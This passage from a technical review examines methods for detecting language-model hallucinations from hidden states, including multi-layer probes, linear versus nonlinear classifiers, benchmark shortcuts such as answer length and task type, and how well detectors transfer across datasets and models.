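The practical benefit is that nobody has to know the best layer in advance. LayerMix beats the middle-layer probe by 1.3 points, which Lee and colleagues translate into 15% to 20% fewer false alarms when the detector catches 90% of hallucinations. They acknowledge that removing the need for a separate layer search matters more than the 0.002 difference. But this benefit comes mostly from the search inside the training data, which a single-layer probe could also use. They report 0.952 for a version of LayerMix that keeps only one layer, but label it "oracle", so it is unclear whether they selected that layer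 using training data or test results.

The pattern holds for other model sizes. Across 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, LayerMix matched or beat the best single layer in 72 of 75 conditions. Its largest gain was 0.8 points, for Qwen3-1.7B on FaithDial.

*HalluTracer* (2026) also averages probe scores across layers, but does so before the model starts to write its answer. It had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 conditions and beat the strongest competing method by up to 4.5 points. That lead isn't comparable to LayerMix's 0.002, which is the advantage over the best possible single layer.

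### Features of the layer trajectory

Lee and colleagues also built simplified detectors to test particular ideas about how the evidence is arranged. Seven of them use several layers:

| Detector | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NODE-Probe | Layers as successive time steps | 0.890 |
| Concatenation | Hidden states at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth | 0.870 |
| CLDP | One number from each of 15 layers | 0.862 |
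| MSTP | Length and cosine features of layers 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps apart | 0.840 |
| RESIDE | Differences between adjacent layers | 0.810 |
| ICR-Offline | Length ratios and cosine similarities of adjacent layers | 0.798 |
| Trajectory shape | 12 numbers describing how hidden-state length changes with depth | 0.773 |

None of these detectors comes close to the 0.952 that a linear probe reaches on a single well-chosen layer. The trajectory-shape detector's 0.773 is respectable for a method that uses only 12 numbers, and its shortfall is unsurprising because it keeps the length of each hidden state but discards the direction.

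The result for concatenation is suspicious because adding two layers to the middle layer lowered the score by seven points. The middle layer alone scores 0.941 with the same kind of classifier and the same value of C. Extra inputs can cause overfitting, but concatenating all 32 layers slightly improved on the last layer in CLAP's ablation, and *Relative Representations* found almost no loss from concatenation. The drop may instead come from using a value of C that suits one layer but not three.

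RESIDE raises a similar doubt. The differences between adjacent layers add up, so that

x(l) = x(0) + [x(1) − x(0)] + … + [x(l) − x(l−1)]

If RESIDE receives the difference at every layer, a linear classifier can sum the differences to recover any later hidden state minus x(0), which depends only on the last token itself. The differences therefore contain nearly all the information in the best layer. A score of 0.810 would show that the classifier failed to extract that information from more than 100,000 inputs, not that changes between layers are uninformative.

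The results from these detectors are therefore weak evidence against trajectory methods in general. Lee and colleagues describe the detectors as tests of hypotheses, not competitors to published methods. NODE-Probe's listed settings are those of an ordinary two-layer network. None of the seven detectors takes a token trajectory as input, so the comparison is not evidence about the CDE in HD-NDEs.

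ICR-Offline shouldn't count as a test of ICR Probe either, because its inputs leave out the attention scores that the ICR Score depends on. Its score of 0.798 is also 22 points above the 0.578 that the main comparison lists under the name ICR Probe. Lee and colleagues say they ran methods designed for generated answers outside the setting those methods were intended for, and that they are not questioning the published results.

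### A different direction for each dataset

The mean shifts from different datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. If false answers had a common signature, the shifts should point the same way in every dataset. Random directions in 4,000 dimensions would average about 0.013, so the shifts are related, but only weakly. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) had already found that linear correctness classifiers trained on different tasks have little in common.

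Lee and colleagues considered two explanations. The datasets may contain different types of hallucination, or they may differ in superficial features such as format. To decide between them, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories. The mean shifts of the halves had a cosine similarity of 0.85, which they take as support for the first explanation. But the halves share a format, a source and a way of writing false answers, so the second explanation could also account for this similarity.

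The results for HaluEval's dialogues and FaithDial count against the first explanation. These two datasets are the most alike, since both consist of conversations with replies based on supplied knowledge, yet their directions have the lowest cosine similarity with all three models, between 0.075 and 0.098. A stronger test would be to write the same type of error in two formats and compare the directions.

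Moving a probe to another dataset was correspondingly difficult. Lee and colleagues trained probes for Mistral-7B on one dataset, then adapted them with 500 labelled examples from another. The average AUROC was 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on the target dataset. The lowest was 0.641, for moving from HaluEval to FaithDial. Lee and colleagues describe this as rapid recovery, but their table doesn't include a probe trained only on the 500 target examples, which might do better. In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 25 labelled examples recovered 90% of the full-data score on GPT-2.

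Probes sometimes transfer to other datasets. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that read the hidden states of a second model as it processes the text. After training on RAGTruth, they scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on HaluEval's question-answering data, but lower on its dialogues and summaries.

The most serious limit appears when the model writes its own answers. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues collected 817 generated answers to TruthfulQA, 370 of them hallucinated. A probe at the best layer scored 0.943 on the paired examples. The mean shift from those examples scored 0.477 on the generated answers, which is consistent with guessing given a standard error of about two points. The cosine similarity between this mean shift and that of the generated answers was −0.095. The model and benchmark were the same for both sets, so changing who wrote the answers was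 enough to make the mean shift useless for detecting hallucinations.

Given the pilot's result, the ranking of detectors on paired examples may not hold for generated answers, the data on which CLAP and ACT-ViT reported their gains. Generated answers may still contain a linear signal, because the pilot tested a direction learned on other data.

Lee and colleagues offer other evidence that the mean shift is more than an artefact of the datasets. A detector that uses only answer length scores at most 0.610, and removing the effect of length changes the probe's AUROC by no more than 0.003. They also added multiples of δ to Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states at layer 18 while it answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Accuracy varied by 5.8 percentage points over the range they tried, and the two extremes fell outside the results for ten random directions.

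By the paper's definition, δ points from correct answers towards false ones, so adding it should make the model less truthful, but the reported accuracy rises. Either the experiment used the opposite sign, which seems likely, or the result contradicts the interpretation. The experiment covers one model and one dataset.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

Many all-layer detectors use nonlinear networks, so part of their advantage could come from a nonlinear decision boundary rather than the extra layers. On Lee and colleagues' data, nonlinearity gave no advantage. The network with dropout and the regularised linear probe differed by at most 0.002 in each of the nine conditions, and their averages were equal.

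Aiersilan (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, using compressed versions of three instruction-tuned models. Across four datasets, the best linear probes scored between 0.904 and 1.000, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small neural networks, never differed from them by more than 0.010. The study tested on 80 of the 400 paired examples in each dataset, so it could easily have missed a gain of a point or two. On the study's synthetic statements, the MLPs were three to six points more accurate at the fixed threshold of 0.5, even though both kinds of probe ranked the statements almost perfectly.

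Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, found the opposite in a different setting. Their probes judge individual tokens in free text, where only a few names, dates or citations may be wrong. They report these results, with recall measured at a false-alarm rate of 10%:

| Dataset | AUROC, linear | AUROC, MLP | Recall, linear | Recall, MLP |
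|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 | 0.689 | 0.702 |
| LongFact, augmented | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| HealthBench | 0.965 | 0.955 | 0.735 | 0.770 |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 | 0.173 | 0.689 |

The AUROC values are doubtful because the paper's accuracy column repeats them to four decimal places in every row, and two different measures would not agree so exactly. Both columns probably hold accuracies, since an AUROC of 0.834 is hard to reconcile with a recall of 0.173 at that false-alarm rate. Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector here, because one that never flags anything is still right about every correct token.

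Recall is a better guide, and it rises by only one to four points on the first three datasets. The large gain on TriviaQA depends on a figure, 0.6891, that is identical to the linear probe's recall on LongFact and could be a copying error. Liang and Wang also trained the MLP with a special combination of losses and don't make clear whether they trained the linear probe the same way. One of those losses refers to trainable adapters inside the language model, although the paper describes the model as frozen.

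Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difference between paired examples and free text, but judging single tokens may matter more than free generation. Suresh and colleagues used generated answers and judged each one as a whole, and a nonlinear probe at the last layer beat a linear one by only about 0.3 points on average. For medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports an average gain of 3.7 points on held-out facts, but in an earlier version of the test the confidence intervals were clearly separate in only one of 16 conditions.

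The strongest challenge to linear probes comes from a November 2026 study by Bhandari and colleagues, in which MLPs beat the best linear probes by 4.8 to 10.0 points on TriviaQA answers from three models with two to three billion parameters. Poor covariance estimates can't explain this gap, because the training sets had between 280 and 600 examples for every entry in a hidden state, and shrinkage changed LDA's AUROC by at most one point. More data did help LDA, which scored 5.4 points higher for Llama-3.2-3B than it did with a sample of 20,000 examples. Lee and colleagues were therefore right that covariance estimation matters, though it isn't the whole explanation.

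The gap may instead come from an unusual choice of labels. Bhandari and colleagues appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probes to tell whether that word was appropriate. Suppose a hidden state contained just two numbers, the first being 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one, the second being 1 for "True" and 0 for "False":

| | "True" appended | "False" appended |
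|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | (1, 1), appropriate | (1, 0), inappropriate |
| False answer | (0, 1), inappropriate | (0, 0), appropriate |

Both classes have the same mean, (0.5, 0.5), so a linear probe fails. An MLP can solve the task by checking whether the two numbers match. It would then beat the linear probe even though correctness was encoded perfectly linearly. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their MLPs may be doing something similar. Training linear and nonlinear probes on the same generated answers with plain correctness labels, at the best layer for each, would show how much of the gap remains.

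## Independent tests of benchmark shortcuts and cross-dataset transfer

A high AUROC shows that a detector's scores agree with a dataset's labels, but not why. If the false answers tend to be longer than the correct ones, or come from a different writer, a detector can score well by responding to that difference alone. It will then fail on data without that difference. Reading more layers does not prevent this, because hidden states encode length, style and type of task as well as any factual information.

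### Length, style and dataset construction

In HaluEval's question-answering data, the correct answers are reference answers from HotpotQA, which are usually a few words long. According to *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT was instructed to write the false answers, and a filter kept the more difficult ones. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that asks which city two skyscrapers are in. The false answer is a full sentence that names both buildings and places them in Albany, while a reference answer needs only the name of the right city. A detector could tell such answers apart by style alone, as it could with MultiHaluDet's TriviaQA data.

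All of Aiersilan's probes scored at least 0.997 on this part of HaluEval, compared with 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA. A nearly perfect score is a reason to check the dataset before crediting the detector.

The simplest check for benchmark shortcuts is a text-only classifier, which the studies of HD-NDEs and MultiHaluDet did not include. The LOTUS tests included something close to it, a classifier that read only the starting vectors of an answer's tokens, and it still scored 0.823 on TruthfulQA.

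Researchers can also test for a shortcut by comparing only answers that match on the suspected feature. *Grounding Probes* reports that response length alone detects hallucinations in RAGTruth with an AUROC of 0.664. When the researchers compared only responses of similar length, their probe's score fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of the probe's performance.

Shuffling the test labels can expose a mistake in the scoring procedure, but it cannot show whether a detector relies on a shortcut, because it breaks the link between the labels and every feature. Suppose every false answer in a dataset is longer than every correct one, so that length alone has an AUROC of 1. After shuffling, length would average 0.5, and so would a detector that recognises real errors.

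Even when the test set is sound, detectors can fail because spurious correlations in the language model's own training data have taught it errors that resemble knowledge. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that detectors, including a linear probe at its best layer, lost much of their precision as the researchers strengthened these correlations. The same happened after they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model further on synthetic facts.

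### Type of task on RAGTruth

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a shortcut in how researchers had used RAGTruth. The dataset combines three tasks: answering questions from a passage, summarising news, and describing a business from JSON data. Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama-2-7B's business descriptions, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

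A rule that flags every business description and nothing else therefore does fairly well. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is

AUROC = (1 + r − f) / 2

where r is the share of hallucinated responses it flags and f is the share of correct responses it flags. If the three tasks were equally common, the rates above would give r = 0.47 and f = 0.12, for an AUROC of 0.67. On the actual test set, the rule reached 0.712. SAPLMA's published score was 0.704, and that of semantic entropy probes was 0.714. ReDeEP, the strongest published method, scored 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version. Like ICR Probe, ReDeEP combines attention with a measure of what the feed-forward blocks change.

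Any detector that reads hidden states could use this shortcut. A linear probe on the last token at the last layer recognised the JSON task perfectly. To remove the shortcut, Dubanowska and colleagues scored each task separately. They also trained a linear probe, a random forest and a classifier on features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks that break a hidden state into more interpretable parts. The AUROC values for Llama-2-7B were:

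| Detector | All tasks together | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.536 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.571 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.523 | 0.641 | 0.615 |
| SAE classifier | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.639 | 0.618 | 0.656 |
| Linear probe | 0.795 | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.661 |

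Within tasks, ReDeEP is barely better than guessing, and the linear probe leads it by 12.5 points. The true lead may be larger. For the linear probe and the random forest, the reported AUROC almost always equals the average recall over the two classes, which happens when AUROC is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. Using verdicts usually lowers AUROC because it discards the ranking among examples with the same verdict.

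The same detail matters more for the transfer results. The next table shows AUROC on SQuAD, for which Llama-2-7B wrote the answers and Llama-3-70B compared them with the reference answers:

| Detector | Trained or tuned on SQuAD | Trained or tuned on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| SAPLMA | | 0.552 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| SAE classifier | 0.668 | 0.485 |
| Linear probe | 0.686 | 0.514 |

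Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that no method transfers, but their evidence is stronger for some methods than for others. The linear probe and the random forest may still have ranked answers well and failed only because their thresholds no longer suited the new data. For example, a probe that gives two false answers scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and two correct ones 0.7 and 0.6 ranks them perfectly, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags all four, and an AUROC calculated from those verdicts is 0.5. SAPLMA's AUROC seems to come from the scores themselves, because in one transfer test it flagged everything and still had an AUROC of 0.44 instead of exactly 0.5. Its 0.552 is therefore better evidence of poor transfer. ReDeEP's result does not show a loss from transfer, because the method did not work on SQuAD even with settings tuned for that dataset.

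### PARALLAX: six approaches and a text control

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried to measure how much of the reported progress comes from dataset construction. In *PARALLAX*, they ran all 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a few of them on 11 other models. Their own six approaches draw on hidden states at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the network's depth and differ in what they compute from them:

| Approach | What it uses | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
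|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Perturbation | Change after corrupting the answer | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| B: Contrastive direction | Similarity to the average difference between correct and false answers | 1.00 | 0.87 | | |
| C: Semantic entropy | Predicted variation in meaning over ten answers | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| D: Activation variance | Variation of hidden states over ten answers | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
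| E: DRIFT | Differences between layers | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| F: Answer expectation | Change from just before the answer token to just after it | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| SAPLMA | One layer, last token | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Text control | Word overlap between answers | 0.98 | 0.69 | | 0.77 |

The text control measures how similar two answers are in wording, giving more weight to rare words. If a detector's AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's, Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the detector's score to the dataset's construction. They discount the perfect scores of approaches B and F on HaluEval for this reason.

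However, the control is flawed. The printed formula compares the false answer with the reference answer, so both members of a pair would get the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5. The code presumably compares the answer under test with the reference. In that case, a correct answer identical to the reference gets the highest score, and 0.98 shows only that someone who has the reference can recognise it. The comparison is still relevant to this study because its HaluEval prompts contain both answers, so the language model could compare them too. It is less relevant to experiments that feed in one answer at a time, for which a text classifier trained on single answers would be a fairer control.

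In a better test, Llama-3.3-70B wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions, and DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Some of that drop may have causes other than benchmark shortcuts, because the model's own mistakes differ from ChatGPT's invented ones and need new labels. The 0.96 figure is also uncertain, since other tables in the paper list DRIFT at 0.91 and 0.64 on HaluEval.

After the controls, the main results left are those of SAPLMA and DRIFT on TruthfulQA and HaluBench. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA scores 0.06 above the text control and DRIFT only 0.04, a margin that should have disqualified DRIFT under the paper's own rule. The HaluBench scores of 0.91 look stronger, but they are mostly for prewritten answers, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat the benchmark as a set of freely generated ones. Ravi and colleagues, who built HaluBench, took about 10,000 of its 15,000 examples from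 HaluEval, the dataset the study criticises. Another 4,000 are reference answers and versions that GPT-4o altered slightly to make them false. Only the 900 examples from RAGTruth are ordinary model responses.

HaluBench's origin also explains the best transfer result, DRIFT's score of 0.725 when trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench. Most other transfers between the study's six datasets scored between 0.45 and 0.60. A few scored far below 0.5, such as 0.307 from RAGTruth to HaluBench. A score that low suggests that the probe learned a feature present in both datasets, but associated with false answers in one and correct answers in the other. Length or style could easily be such a feature.

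### Differences between layers compared with plain concatenation

*PARALLAX* also contains a direct test of whether the change between layers adds anything. For each pair of layers a and b, DRIFT computes

φ(a, b) = [h(b) − h(a), cos(h(a), h(b)), ‖h(b) − h(a)‖]

where h is the hidden state averaged over the answer's tokens. Four layers form six pairs, and a hidden state in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries, so a logistic regression receives 6 × 8,194 = 49,164 numbers. A second version, DRIFT-concat, places the hidden states of the layers at 60%, 70% and 80% side by side and leaves out the differences. The average AUROC values over 12 language models were:

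| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| DRIFT-concat | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| SAPLMA | 0.706 | 0.879 |

DRIFT-concat beats DRIFT with all 12 models on TruthfulQA and with eight on HaluBench. Giving a linear classifier the difference h(b) − h(a) adds nothing if it already receives h(a) and h(b), because it can do the subtraction itself. But it can't recover the two states from the difference alone. If one entry goes from 5 to 7 in a false answer and from 1 to 3 in a correct one, the difference is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't help the classifier tell the answers apart. The six differences also contain only three independent vectors, because the change from the first layer to the fourth is the sum of the three steps between them. A linear classifier could not have computed the cosines and lengths by itself, but these did not make up for the information lost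 by taking differences.

Reading several layers brought little benefit here either. DRIFT-concat beats SAPLMA by an average of 1.2 points on TruthfulQA, but this lead comes entirely from two Qwen3 models. SAPLMA is slightly ahead on average over the other ten. With hidden states averaged over tokens, using all four layers instead of the best single layer raised the score on Llama-3.3-70B from 0.718 to 0.729. SAPLMA reached 0.751 using the last token at one layer.

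The test covers only linear classifiers and layers between 60% and 85% of the network's depth, so a nonlinear detector could still find a signal in the path through the earlier layers. The study also did not test ACT-ViT. The method it lists as "ACT" is a different one, designed to steer a model's answers.

### Transfer between sets of factual questions

The clearest contrary evidence comes from *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper first titled *HALT*. Its detector, also called DRIFT, is unrelated to the one of the same name in *PARALLAX*. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues trained the detector on one question-answering dataset and tested it on others without retraining. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, most AUROC values in these tests were between 0.75 and 0.93.

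This detector is a small transformer that attends over the hidden states of all the question's tokens, with or without the answer's tokens, at a single layer. It therefore follows hidden states across tokens rather than across layers. For the transfer tests, the researchers fixed the layer at 19 of 28 instead of choosing the best one for each target dataset. The figures above are for questions with answers. When the detector read only the question, most transfers still scored between 0.72 and 0.88.

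A detector that hasn't seen the answer can only predict whether the model is likely to get the question wrong. On the datasets used for training, with the best layer for each, the question alone gave an average AUROC of 0.84, and adding the answer raised it to 0.89. Most of what transfers may therefore be a signal that a question is difficult for the model. This signal is useful because a system can pass hard questions to a stronger model before the first one starts to answer, but detecting difficulty is easier than telling a correct answer from a false one.

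The datasets are also fairly similar. TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions all ask for short facts that the model has to recall without a source text. MMLU-Pro differs more, with multiple-choice questions from 14 academic and professional subjects. In all four, the model wrote the answers and GPT-4o labelled them by the same rule. Even so, the detector transferred better than ICR Probe and CLAP, whose scores fell close to chance on some transfers between sets of factual questions. The paper has no transfer scores for a simpler probe or for the model's output probabilities, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to the detector itself.

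### One probe for six answer-writing models

A detector may also have to work on answers written by a new model. *Grounding Probes* addresses this with a second model, the observer, which reads the source text, the question and the finished response. A linear probe classifies the observer's hidden states from one middle layer, averaged over the response. With four observers, the probe scored between 0.879 and 0.894 on RAGTruth's test data.

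Unlike ReDeEP, this probe keeps most of its score when each task is evaluated separately. With the largest observer, Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 0.859 over RAGTruth's three tasks, compared with 0.894 when the tasks were pooled. Its scores for the six models that wrote the responses ranged from 0.811 for GPT-4 to 0.916 for Llama-2-13B. The GPT-4 figure is imprecise because only 42 of that model's 450 responses contained hallucinations.

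To test transfer to an unfamiliar model, the researchers left one model's responses out of training, along with every source text they used for testing. AUROC changed by only −0.003 on average, and by −0.018 to +0.013 for individual models. So a detector doesn't need many layers, or even access to the model that wrote the answer, to work for several models. But all six models responded to the same kinds of prompt, and the same annotation rules applied to all of them. When transferred to HaluEval, the probe scored only 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. It did better on HaluEval's questions, where a tendency to flag long answers could have helped it.

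### Why the results conflict

The sharpest disagreement is about a single dataset. On RAGTruth, single-layer probes range from useless to good:

| Study | Detector | Training responses | Tokens | All tasks | Average within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | SAPLMA | 400 | Last | 0.46 | |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Linear probe, Llama-2-7B | Under 3,000 | Last | 0.795 | 0.661 |
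| *Grounding Probes* | Linear probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 15,090 | Average | 0.894 | 0.859 |

The near-chance scores on RAGTruth are more likely due to Hussain and Kantarcioglu's small sample than to the benchmark's difficulty. Their 500 responses left 400 for training, far fewer than the 8,192 entries in each hidden state. They attribute the scores to difficulty, although their own table lists activation variance at 0.78. Li and colleagues had their models write new responses to RAGTruth's prompts. On those responses, SAPLMA had AUROC values between 0.70 and 0.78 with four models, while ICR Probe scored between 0.53 and 0.60.

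Which tokens the probe reads and how it is regularised also matter. In *Grounding Probes*, averaging over the response beat reading a single token near its end by at least 10 points when each used its best layer. Compressing the hidden states to 512 numbers, which limits the probe's capacity, added another 3 to 10 points. Differences this large can hide any effect of reading more layers.

A change of labelling rule between datasets can look like a failure to transfer. Ravi and colleagues count a factually wrong answer as faithful if the source text supports it, whereas a trivia dataset counts it as false. Suresh and colleagues, who developed CLAP, counted refusals as hallucinations, while Li and colleagues left them out. *Grounding Probes* gives an idea of how much a mismatch in training data can lower scores. Probes trained on up to 428,619 trivia-style answers, labelled for correctness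 and without a source text, scored between 0.642 and 0.723 on RAGTruth, while probes trained on 15,090 examples of the right kind scored at least 0.879. The two sets of probes also differed in their layers, numerical precision and compression, so the labels and the missing source text don't account for the whole gap.

The types of error also differ between datasets. Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge that their detector recognises uncertainty and can't find errors that a model learned from incorrect training data. TruthfulQA consists largely of questions that invite popular misconceptions, which a model may repeat with confidence. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say this is why activation variance scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, where the variance was lower for false answers than for correct ones. Their explanation works only if they decided in advance that higher variance would indicate a false answer,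 because a classifier trained on TruthfulQA would have learned the reverse.

Moving from prewritten to generated answers can change who made the errors, how the answers are worded and who labelled them, all at once. This may be why the mean shift from TruthfulQA's paired examples was useless on answers that Qwen2.5 wrote to the same benchmark's questions. The directions that separate correct from false answers are also nearly orthogonal between datasets. Bhatnagar and colleagues kept the language model, the labelling rule and the use of generated answers constant, and their detector transferred. Testing it on TruthfulQA with the same model and rule would show whether it also works when the model is confidently wrong.
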